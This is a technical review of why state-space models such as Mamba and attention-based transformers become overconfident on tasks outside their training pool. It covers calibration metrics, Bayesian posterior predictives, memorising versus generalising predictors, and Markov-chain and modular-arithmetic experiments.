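# Overconfidence on unseen tasks in state-space and attention sequence models

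## Confidence, unseen tasks and the two kinds of sequence model

A sequence model reads a series of items (words, measurements, coin flips) and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. It is overconfident when those probabilities are higher than its accuracy justifies. Attention models, or transformers, keep the earlier items available and recalculate how much each one matters for every prediction. Most large language models are built this way. State-space models combine each new item into a memory of fixed size. The main examples are Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. Both kinds of model can do in-context learning, which means inferring a task from examples in the input without changing their weights.

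Suppose an engineer trains a sequence model on flips of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Each training sequence comes from only one of the coins. The model then receives twenty flips of a third coin, which is fair, and twelve of them are heads. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 90%, although the true chance is 50%. This happens because training contained only the two biased coins, and twelve heads and eight tails are 6,561 times more likely with the first coin than with the second.

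Real networks do something close to this. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the set was small, the network learned to identify which chain had produced a sequence and retrieve its transition probabilities, but it failed on chains outside the set. Gibson and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions were from those of several reference predictors, so their result is about error rather than confidence. But a network that retrieves the wrong chain's probabilities will also be as confident as those probabilities imply.

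The question is whether state-space models are more prone to this overconfidence than transformers, and why either family is overconfident. One hypothesis is that state-space models are more prone to it because their fixed-size memory might lose the evidence that a task is new. The *task pool* is the set of distinct tasks that the training sequences come from (two coins, in the example), and an *unseen task* is any task outside that pool.

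### How each family uses its context

A state-space model carries a block of numbers, its state, from one position to the next. At step $t$ it updates the state $h$ with the new input $x_t$ and then reads an output $y_t$ from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the new input enters, and $C_t$ which parts of the state reach the output. Later layers turn $y_t$ into probabilities for the next item. In older models of the family, the three matrices are the same at every step. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) contrasts Mamba, whose dynamics can change with the current input, with S4, a predecessor whose dynamics stay constant through time. "Selective" refers to this dependence on the input.

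Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, write out the version in Mamba-2. There $A_t$ shrinks to a single number between 0 and 1,

$$a_t = \exp(-a\,\Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\langle w,\,x_t\rangle + \delta}\right),$$

where $a$, $w$ and $\delta$ are learned, and the same $\Delta_t$ also multiplies the new input before it enters the state. If $\Delta_t$ is close to 0, then $a_t$ is close to 1 and almost nothing new enters, so the token leaves the state as it was. If $\Delta_t$ is large, the old state fades and the new token takes its place. With $a = 1$, a step of 0.01 preserves 99% of the old state and a step of 3 preserves 5%. A short convolution also mixes each token with the few before it, so that what enters the state can reflect a pair or a short run of tokens.

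Attention works on stored tokens. Each layer computes three vectors for every token, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far, and the weights depend on how well the current query matches each key:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

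The exponentials and the division by their sum are the softmax, which makes the weights positive and gives them a total of 1. (Practical models also rescale the products and add information about position.)

The main difference between the two families is when they set a past token's weight. Unrolling the state-space update gives a past token $s$ the weight $A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s$, which depends on the tokens that arrived after it and before the query. Attention sets the weight of token $s$ only when the query arrives. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, describe the difference in terms of memory, with transformers retaining past tokens within a window for direct access and state-space models compressing the past into a recurrent state.

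*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) trains a small transformer and a small Mamba model on one prediction problem, each with nine layers of width 256. The transformer stores a key and a value per layer for each token, or 2 × 256 × 9 = 4,608 numbers per token. The Mamba model has 16 state dimensions per channel. Assuming each layer doubles the number of channels, as is typical, its state holds 512 × 16 × 9 = 73,728 numbers at any sequence length. The two models store the same amount at 16 tokens, and by 1,000 tokens the transformer stores about 60 times as much. The transformer's training compute also grows with the square of the sequence length, because it scores every token against every earlier one.

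A state-space model's output depends on the past only through its state, as a proof in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) makes explicit. Two contexts that lead to the same state therefore get identical probabilities, and so the same confidence, even if only one of them held clear signs of an unfamiliar task. Because the state has a fixed size, some different contexts must lead to the same state once inputs are long enough. Hybrid models, which combine state-space or other recurrent layers with attention layers, keep some stored tokens and so avoid part of this restriction.

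### Measuring confidence

Write $q(y)$ for the probability that a model assigns to outcome $y$. *Log loss*, the quantity that nearly all of these models minimise in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability on what actually happened, averaged over $n$ predictions:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_i(y_i).$$

Log loss in base 2 is measured in bits. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.15 bits, 0.5 produces 1 bit and 0.01 produces 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Language-model papers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits.

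*Predictive entropy* describes how spread out a prediction is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_{y} q(y) \log_2 q(y).$$

Low entropy means high confidence. A 50/50 forecast of a coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 forecast has 0.47 bits. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so entropy alone can't show whether the confidence is justified.

It also combines different reasons for being unsure. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data a model sees, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric. GPT-4o mini lacked knowledge when it gave the seventh decimal of the square root of 2 as 6, since the correct digit is 5. Epistemic uncertainty is the more interesting kind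 for unseen tasks, because a model should have more of it when it has not met a task before.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Take a prediction's confidence to be the highest probability in it. In a calibrated model, 80% of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) traces to work by Naeini and colleagues in 2015. One sorts the predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of equal width, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the absolute differences, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

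$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

The *signed confidence gap* drops the bins and the absolute value:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{conf}_i - \text{accuracy}.$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

Suppose a model makes ten yes-or-no predictions, five with confidence 0.8 and five with confidence 0.6. Three of the first five are right and two of the other five are right, so overall accuracy is 5/10 = 0.5. Accuracy is 0.6 in the 0.8 bin and 0.4 in the 0.6 bin, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in each. ECE is therefore ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The first row of the table shows these figures, and the other rows keep the same ten confidences but change which answers were right.

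| Right at confidence 0.8 | Right at confidence 0.6 | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 1.10 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 |

ECE is 0.2 in every row. The model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the middle one. In the bottom row, it is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel in the signed gap. An experiment that reports a higher ECE for Mamba than for a transformer therefore does not show whether Mamba was more overconfident. However, the absolute value of the signed gap can never exceed ECE.

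The bottom row also shows a weakness of the signed gap, which is zero even though the model is miscalibrated at both confidence levels. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and the bottom row would score a perfect 0 if all ten predictions were in one bin. Log loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a model can have a lower log loss simply because it gets more answers right.

A reliability diagram avoids some of these problems by plotting accuracy for each confidence bin. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal, and bars below it mean overconfidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) presents such diagrams for the transformer language model Mistral-7B on data outside its training distribution, and identifies overconfidence as the main failure.

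Some studies ask a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which is distinct from the model's internal probabilities. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked, gives its confidence as 100%. *Blind Spots* (2026) measures the signed gap between stated confidence and success rate. Using only the task description, each model estimated its chance of completing a computer-terminal task. On one benchmark, the estimates exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence rose to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

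In synthetic experiments researchers can often work out the ideal answer exactly, and then a stricter comparison is possible. The ideal is the *posterior predictive*, the prediction that results from averaging over all possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the context. Agarwal and colleagues compare entropies at each of $L$ positions:

$$\text{entropy error} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \bigl|\,H_{\text{model}}(t) - H_{\text{Bayes}}(t)\,\bigr|.$$

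This measure discards the sign, as ECE does, so a large value could come from too much confidence or too little. It can also miss a plain mistake. A forecast of 90% heads and a forecast of 90% tails have the same entropy, and a model that gave one where the other was right would score zero error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the general point and also check whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

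$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It equals the extra log loss that a forecaster pays for using $q$ when the truth is $p$. For the fair coin and the 90% forecast, the extra cost is 0.74 bits per flip.

### Shifts in task, input and length

Distribution shift is any difference between training and test data. Results under one kind of shift are weak evidence about results under another, and "out of distribution" in a paper's abstract can refer to any kind.

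In a *task shift*, the rule that links context to answer is new, though how new varies widely. Gibson and colleagues drew their test chains from the same wide distribution as the task pool, so the chains were unseen but of a familiar type. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tests a larger shift. Each task is a direction on a sphere, training covers a cap around one pole, and the test tasks lie near the opposite pole. The transformers generalized to those distant tasks only once the training cap extended roughly 120 degrees from its pole. The experiment again measured loss and did not include state-space models.

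An *input shift* changes the inputs but not the rule the model applies to them. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an example with Laya, a model that attaches confidence scores to decisions about text. Putting the text in capital letters changed none of the right answers, yet Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its macro-averaged ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Maya-v1, a fine-tuned model, was much better calibrated on ordinary text, but its ECE also rose, from 0.056 to 0.202. A correction fitted on ordinary text reduced Laya's ECE on capitalised text to 0.169, while one fitted on capitalised text reduced it to 0.116.

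In a *length shift*, the model receives longer sequences than it did in training. For example, Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences with 20 prediction positions and tested on 30 and 50. Length should be treated separately because a longer context usually carries more evidence about the task, so both the correct confidence and the difficulty of computing it change. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) studies long inputs for Mamba and Mamba-2, but it measures perplexity, and it uses "calibrating" to mean fitting scaling factors inside the model, not calibrating probabilities. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* tests the same trained models on changed tasks and on longer inputs, and a failure on one of those tests would not imply a failure on the other.

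### The optimum of log loss, and where its guarantee stops

Training on log loss has a definite target. Let $\theta$ stand for the task, $\pi(\theta)$ for how often each task occurs in training, $c$ for the context, which consists of examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and $x$ for the new query. Once $c$ and $x$ are fixed, the outcome $y$ follows some distribution $p(y \mid x, c)$, and the expected log loss of a prediction $q$ splits in two:

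$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(y)\bigr] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The model has no influence on the first term. The second is smallest, at zero, when $q = p$. Since the context does not reveal the task with certainty, $p$ is itself an average over tasks, so the best possible prediction is

$$q^{*}(y) = \int w_c(\theta)\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\, d\theta, \qquad w_c(\theta) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, L_c(\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\, L_c(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

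Here $L_c(\theta)$ is the probability that task $\theta$ would have produced the answers in the context, and $w_c(\theta)$ is the resulting probability of the task given that context. This weighted average is the posterior predictive. Agarwal and colleagues state the result as a theorem and add that it holds for any architecture. The theorem identifies the function that minimizes expected log loss, but it doesn't establish whether a given network can represent or learn that function. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* describes prior-data fitted networks, which are trained on synthetic tasks with a chosen $\pi$ in order to approximate $q^{*}$.

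For coins and Markov chains the integral often reduces to counting. Bondaschi and colleagues work it out for two symbols when the transition probabilities follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. If the current context has appeared $n$ times before, and symbol $j$ followed it $n_j$ times, then

$$q^{*}(j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta},$$

where $\beta = 1$ makes every set of probabilities equally likely. This is Laplace smoothing, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) derives the same form for chains whose next symbol depends on several previous ones. A single coin is the simplest case. A model that had learned from coins of every possible bias would respond to twelve heads in twenty flips with 13/22, or 59%.

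The optimum $q^{*}$ is calibrated as long as test tasks occur with the same frequencies as in training. Among contexts where $q^{*}$ assigns 80% to an outcome, the outcome happens 80% of the time, because $q^{*}$ is the conditional frequency. This calibration holds on average over tasks, but not necessarily for any one of them. The 59% forecast is nine points too high for the fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 95% of the time and has shown nineteen heads in twenty flips, the same formula gives 20/22, or 91%, which is four points too low. An experiment on a single unseen task can therefore find a confidence gap even in the optimal predictor.

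The guarantee no longer applies if the frequencies change. Over all possible runs of twenty flips from the fair coin, the ideal predictor for the two-coin pool has a mean confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.5, a signed gap of +0.33. The gap widens with longer runs because exact ties between heads and tails, the only runs that leave the predictor undecided, become rarer. The predictor starts with about half a bit of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which coin is being flipped. After the twelve heads and eight tails of the opening example, less than a thousandth of a bit of this is left, and almost all of the predictor's remaining uncertainty is the known noise of a coin that isn't being flipped.

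Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give two versions of $q^{*}$ that share a formula but integrate over different sets of tasks, either the training pool alone or the full space of possible tasks. The pool version is the optimum for training on a finite pool, so a network that generalises to unseen tasks has in a sense not fully minimised its training loss. The number of tasks in the pool strongly affects which version a transformer ends up near.

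By the same argument, the error can also be underconfidence. Suppose the pool had held a 60% coin and a 40% coin, and the new coin landed heads 95% of the time. The ideal predictor for that pool would settle on 60% heads and be right on 95% of flips, a gap of −0.35. Training on tasks that look deterministic tends to cause overconfidence on noisier tasks, and the reverse holds for training on noisy tasks. Whether a family of models is overconfident on unseen tasks therefore depends partly on which tasks the experimenters chose for training.

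The guarantee also fails for contexts that cannot occur in training, because log loss contains no term for them. If an input contains a value or reaches a length that training excluded, every possible prediction has the same training loss, so the network's output depends on its architecture and optimisation. Practical evidence is consistent with this. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to report reliable confidence on mathematics problems, then tests them on other question sets. Calibration improves on two of these sets, but the paper still describes calibration outside the training distribution as challenging.

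Neither architecture guarantees calibration on unseen tasks. Both are trained toward the same optimum, and if both reached it, they would be overconfident on the same contexts by the same amount. Any difference in overconfidence between Mamba and a transformer must come from how closely each approximates the optimum with finite data and model size, or from how each behaves on contexts that the training loss did not cover.

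## Transformers trained on a limited set of tasks

A sequence model without state-space layers can also be overconfident on unseen tasks. A limited task pool is enough to cause this, even in a predictor that makes no calculation errors. For example, the pool might still hold two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, while the new coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the expected result of twenty flips is twelve heads.

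As with the fair coin, twelve heads and eight tails put the odds at 6,561 to 1 in favour of the 0.9 coin, because each head multiplies the odds by nine and each tail divides them by nine, leaving $9^{12-8}$. The ideal predictor for this pool therefore still gives heads a probability of 0.90. The entropy of that forecast is 0.47 bits (0.325 nats, using natural logarithms), which would be the predictor's average loss if the forecast were right. Its expected loss on the new coin is 1.42 bits (0.984 nats), while the lowest possible loss is 0.97 bits (0.673 nats). After twenty flips, the predictor therefore does worse than a 50/50 guess, which has a loss of 1 bit.

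| Predictor | Chance of heads after 12 heads in 20 | Entropy (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) | Chance of heads after 60 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two-coin pool | 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| Ideal if every bias is equally likely | 13/22 = 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 61/102 = 0.60 |
| True probabilities of the new coin | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

More flips don't help the first predictor, because they only show which of its two coins fits better. The odds depend on heads minus tails, which grows by an average of 20 every hundred flips of the new coin. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds favor the 0.9 coin by 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, to 1. In general, the weight goes to whichever task in the pool has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. That divergence is 0.45 bits for the 0.9 coin and 1.08 bits for the 0.1 coin, so the predictor's average loss settles at 0.45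 bits per flip above the minimum, however long the sequence gets.

The flips do contain evidence that the coin is new, since the 0.9 coin gives twelve heads or fewer in only about one of every 2,400 runs of twenty flips. But Bayes' rule compares the tasks in the pool only with each other, so a context that fits all of them badly can produce the same weights as one that fits one of them well. Four heads in four flips, an ordinary result for the 0.9 coin, also give odds of 6,561 to 1 and so the same forecast. The ideal predictor for this pool needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails, which doesn't show whether the coin is new. Training on a small pool therefore doesn't reward a model for keeping evidence that a task is new, even if its architecture stores every token.

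The problem depends on the pool excluding all other coins. If 1% of the training sequences had come from coins of every possible bias, then after twelve heads in twenty flips the ideal predictor would put 73% of its weight on that wider group and predict heads with probability 0.67 instead of 0.90. Further flips would bring the prediction closer to 0.60.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

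Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the two versions of the posterior predictive *memorising* and *generalising*. For a pool of $D$ tasks, the memorising predictor $M$ averages over only those tasks, and the generalising predictor $G$ averages over the whole distribution that the pool came from. "Memorising" refers to tasks rather than training sequences, which can all be different, as they were in these experiments.

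One of their experiments is a larger version of the coin example. An urn contains balls of eight types, in proportions drawn from a distribution that makes every set of proportions equally likely. Each training sequence consists of 128 draws, with replacement, from one of $D$ urns. The generalising predictor gives type $j$ a probability of $(n_j + 1)/(n + 8)$ after $n$ draws, of which $n_j$ were of that type. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers with different values of $D$ and compared the output $h$ of each network with both predictors throughout training:

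$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right).$$

Here $d$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The score is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor.

For a fixed amount of training, networks trained on few urns behaved like $M$ and networks trained on many urns behaved like $G$. For intermediate numbers of urns, a network first came close to $G$ and then moved to $M$ as training continued. The same pattern appeared in the regression and classification tasks.

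Wurgaft and colleagues explain both shifts with a trade-off between training loss and complexity. $M$ achieves a lower training loss than $G$, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, and calculate the weights from each predictor's loss and complexity using a formula with three fitted parameters. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions not used for fitting.

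They measured distances between predictions, not calibration, but the weighted average can be used to estimate a partly memorising network's forecasts. With equal weights on $M$ and $G$, the forecast for the 60% coin after twelve heads in twenty flips would be 0.75, which is 15 points too high. Overconfidence on unseen tasks can therefore vary with how far memorisation has gone.

Real transformers can also differ from the ideal pool predictor in ways that help. In regression, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* found that transformers had lower error than the Bayes-optimal predictor on tasks far from the training range. The two-coin calculation describes the predictor that training on a finite pool favors, and a network that doesn't match it may be less overconfident.

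### Pool size in Markov-chain experiments

To predict a Markov chain, a model has to learn a table of transition probabilities with one row for each current state. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on pools of 1 to 10,000 chains with 30 states each. They drew each row from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, so in most rows a few next states have most of the probability. They then tested the networks on sequences from 10,000 new transition tables and compared the loss with that of an oracle that used the true probabilities.

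The outcome depended on the number of training chains and the width of the network. With few chains, training loss fell while loss on new chains rose, most clearly in wide networks. Networks with a width of 32 or less that were trained on many chains neither memorised them nor learned a general rule. Wide networks trained on many chains switched abruptly to estimating a new chain's probabilities from context.

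Relabelling states can also make a pool more diverse without collecting more chains. Lepage and colleagues trained a network on a single chain but randomly relabelled its 30 states for every sequence. The network generalised about as well as one that saw a new chain in every training sequence. Relabelling turns one transition table into as many as 30! tables, which is too many to memorise.

In another test, the researchers changed the wider distribution by keeping the training parameter at 0.1 and raising the test parameter, which spreads each row over more next states. The standard network's error increased substantially. Cross-entropy does not show the direction of the error, but the ideal predictor suggests overconfidence. Suppose a state has appeared once before and state $j$ followed it. With the training parameter, the ideal probability of $j$ is $(1 + 0.1)/(1 + 30 \times 0.1)$, or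 27.5%. If the true parameter were 1, it would be $(1+1)/(1+30)$, or 6.5%. Unlike the two-coin predictor, a predictor using the training parameter would recover with more data. After 100 visits with ten moves to $j$, the two parameters give 9.8% and 8.5%.

Gibson and colleagues used chains with ten states and drew each row so that all sets of probabilities were equally likely. They compared the network with four ideal predictors. Two of these memorise and two generalise, and within each pair one uses only how often each state occurs while the other uses transitions between neighbouring states. The network always began by predicting from state frequencies alone. What happened next depended on the number of chains:

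| Chains in the pool | Behaviour of the network |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises the chains and fails on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises first, then memorises if training continues long enough |
| Above about 7,000 | Appears to keep generalising |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. The time between the start of generalisation and the first sign of memorisation grew steeply as the pool got larger, and a curve fitted to these times went to infinity near 7,000 chains. A second estimate, based on the fraction of chains the network had memorised, was about 5,000.

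The middle range matters most in practice. Longer training in this range improves the loss on the training tasks but worsens it on unseen ones. Validation on new sequences from the training tasks would not reveal the problem, since a network that memorises those tasks does very well on such sequences. Detecting it requires holding out whole tasks.

A memorising network's confidence on new chains is simplest to calculate for a pool of one chain. A ten-state row drawn in this way gives its most likely next state an average probability of 0.29. On an unrelated chain, that state comes next 10% of the time, so the signed gap is +0.19. The expected log loss is 4.1 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for giving all ten states equal probability. In a larger pool, the best-fitting chain would resemble the new one more closely, and the gap would probably be smaller.

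Networks sometimes generalise even though memorising gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that, near the lower threshold, the outcome depends on whether a network learns to generalise or to memorise faster. Slowing only the learning of the generalising circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the identity of the chain to a later layer, which speeds up memorisation, raised it tenfold. Complexity alone would not explain the doubling, because that intervention left both the data and the set of possible solutions unchanged. The upper threshold seems to depend instead on capacity, mainly on how many transition tables the last part of the network can store and retrieve.

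### The circuits and what they keep from the context

Gibson and colleagues also traced how the network computes each kind of prediction. They replaced the value carried by each connection with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the output changed.

The generalising network uses a *statistical induction head*. The first attention layer attaches a copy of the previous state to each state. The second layer averages the earlier states whose attached copy matches the current state. If the current state is 4, it averages the states that followed earlier 4s, which gives the observed frequencies of transitions from 4.

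The memorising network also pairs each state with the previous one, but its second attention layer spreads its weight broadly over the sequence and averages over all pairs:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The function $\lambda$ turns a pair of neighbouring states into a vector, $\varphi_n$ is the average of these vectors, and $\psi$ combines that average with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$. The researchers call $\varphi_n$ a *task vector*. When they took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it into the network while it processed a sequence from another chain, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. From the vector, linear decoders could read the probability of each chain in the pool better than the observed transition frequencies.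 Lepage and colleagues likewise saw uniform attention in their memorising networks.

This bears on the idea that a fixed-size memory causes overconfidence. A transformer keeps every past token available, but this does not prevent overconfidence if it has not learned to use them during training. The memorising network reduces the tokens to a fixed-size average before it predicts, and Gibson and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could compute the same average.

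A network that keeps only a fixed-size summary can also generalise. The researchers built a small model that kept only the averaging step and varied the length of the vector $\varphi_n$. With many training chains and a vector of at least about 100 numbers, one for each entry in the 10 × 10 transition table, the model came close to the ideal generalising predictor. With few chains, it memorised even when the vector was long enough to hold the whole table. Mamba differs from this model in that it can let old inputs fade, but Bondaschi and colleagues found that it can also learn to count transitions.

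### The posterior implied by a transformer's own continuations

A network whose predictions are close to the memorising predictor's does not necessarily represent the task in the same way, because two predictors can give the same next-flip probability with different uncertainty about the task. After ten heads and ten tails, the two-coin predictor forecasts 50% because it gives its two coins equal probability, while the predictor for all biases forecasts 50% because it estimates that the coin is roughly fair. One more head would move the two-coin forecast to 82% but the all-biases forecast to only 52%.

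Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, propose a way to recover that uncertainty. They call a transformer *Bayes-filtered* if it was trained on sequences generated by first drawing a task and then drawing data from it. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, samples many continuations of a prompt from the network, feeding each sampled item back in as input. For coin flips, one then calculates the fraction of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these fractions approximates the network's implied posterior, meaning the distribution over tasks that would account for its predictions. Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior.

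The method worked well on a network trained on coins of every bias. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the fractions closely followed the exact posterior. Aswadi and colleagues then trained networks on small pools. For urns with 12 types of ball, they trained on a pool of eight urns and then gave the network 16 draws from an urn outside the pool. The implied posterior again matched the memorising posterior, which puts all its weight on the eight training urns, so the network continued the sequence as if it came from urns it had seen in training.

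The Markov chain experiment used a pool of four chains with ten states each and a prompt of eight states. The implied posterior on an unseen chain again resembled the memorising one, though less closely. The prompt contains only seven transitions, which is little evidence about a transition table with 100 entries. With larger pools, the implied posteriors for both urns and chains moved towards the generalising one.

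The method assumes that the network's continuations satisfy certain symmetry conditions, such as that the order of draws from an urn does not affect their joint probability. An ideal predictor meets these conditions, but nobody has shown that a trained network does. In regression, the implied posterior on an unseen task matched neither reference, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the method was responsible. The urn result is more convincing because the posterior matched a specific prediction, and a failure of the method would be unlikely to produce that match by chance.

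### Epistemic uncertainty in modular arithmetic

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, measured uncertainty directly. Their tasks have the form

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29},$$

where the pair $(a, b)$ defines the task and "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. For $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the inputs $x = 4$ and $y = 10$ give 62, so the answer is 4. A six-layer transformer received examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$ and had to infer the rule. The pool held 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 of the 841 possible tasks, and the researchers tested on 256 others. They also held out some input pairs, so they could test new tasks with familiar inputs separately from new tasks with new inputs.

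To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they sampled several versions of the network's weights from an approximate posterior. They obtained this posterior in two ways: IVON, which learns a distribution over all the weights during training, and a Laplace approximation, which adds one to the last layer afterwards. With $S$ sampled networks that predict $p_1, \dots, p_S$, the epistemic part is

$$\text{EU} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s\right) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p_s).$$

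This quantity is large when the networks disagree. If one network assigns probability 1 to the answer 4 and another assigns probability 1 to 17, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it epistemic. The quantity measures uncertainty about the weights, whereas the two-coin predictor's epistemic uncertainty is about which task produced the context.

With small task pools, epistemic uncertainty was high on every test set and made up most of the total uncertainty. It dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, where the network also became accurate on unseen tasks with familiar inputs. The network became accurate on unseen tasks with new inputs only with the largest pools, and this accuracy depended on how many input pairs were used in training.

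Uncertainty was high on unseen tasks until the network could solve them, and then it fell. The network does better here than the two-coin predictor, whose uncertainty about the task almost disappears while its forecast stays wrong. But uncertainty was also high on familiar tasks with new inputs. It reflected the network's failure so far to learn the general rule, and did not distinguish unseen tasks from familiar ones.

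If disagreement makes up most of the total entropy, the individual networks' entropy averages less than half of it. The total cannot exceed $\log_2 29$, or 4.9 bits, so the individual entropy averaged less than 2.4 bits, equivalent to about five equally likely answers out of 29. A network with low accuracy and predictions that narrow would probably be overconfident, and its user could detect this only by comparing it with other sampled networks.

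Qchohi and Rossi list expected calibration error (ECE) among the quantities they computed for every test set, but they publish no ECE values from before or after generalisation. Without those values, their results show that epistemic uncertainty changed but do not establish that calibration improved.

They also varied the context given to trained networks. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 1 to 32, while epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell sharply. When they replaced some of the answers in the context with random numbers, accuracy fell and both kinds of uncertainty increased. Epistemic uncertainty increased more with the Laplace method than with IVON, so the size of the increase depends on how one approximates the posterior.

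During training, epistemic uncertainty peaked before accuracy reached its threshold, then collapsed. Qchohi and Rossi propose this collapse as a sign of generalisation that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. They support this with a simplified model, Bayesian linear regression, in which a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance. In that model, the epistemic uncertainty about success is the binary entropy of the actual probability of success. It peaks when that probability is 50%, well before accuracy reaches 95%. However, the entropy is 0.29 bits whether a model is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time, so a low value alone can't distinguish generalisation from confident error. In the simplified model, the collapse indicates generalisation because it follows a peak, so one would need to track uncertainty throughout training.

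## Mamba and attention tested on the same unseen tasks

To compare overconfidence directly, researchers would have to train Mamba and a transformer on the same limited task pool, then compare each model's confidence with its accuracy on tasks outside the pool. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that does this. The sweep by Lepage and colleagues from 1 to 10,000 Markov chains would suit this comparison if repeated with Mamba and with confidence recorded as well as loss.

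The closest published comparison is by Bondaschi and colleagues, who trained Mamba and transformers on Markov chains and compared their forecasts with the ideal ones. Every sequence came from a newly drawn chain, so neither model had a fixed pool to memorise, and the test chains were new but of the same type as the training chains. Mamba's forecasts were closer to the ideal than the transformers'. Other comparisons on unseen discrete tasks report accuracy or error but not confidence.

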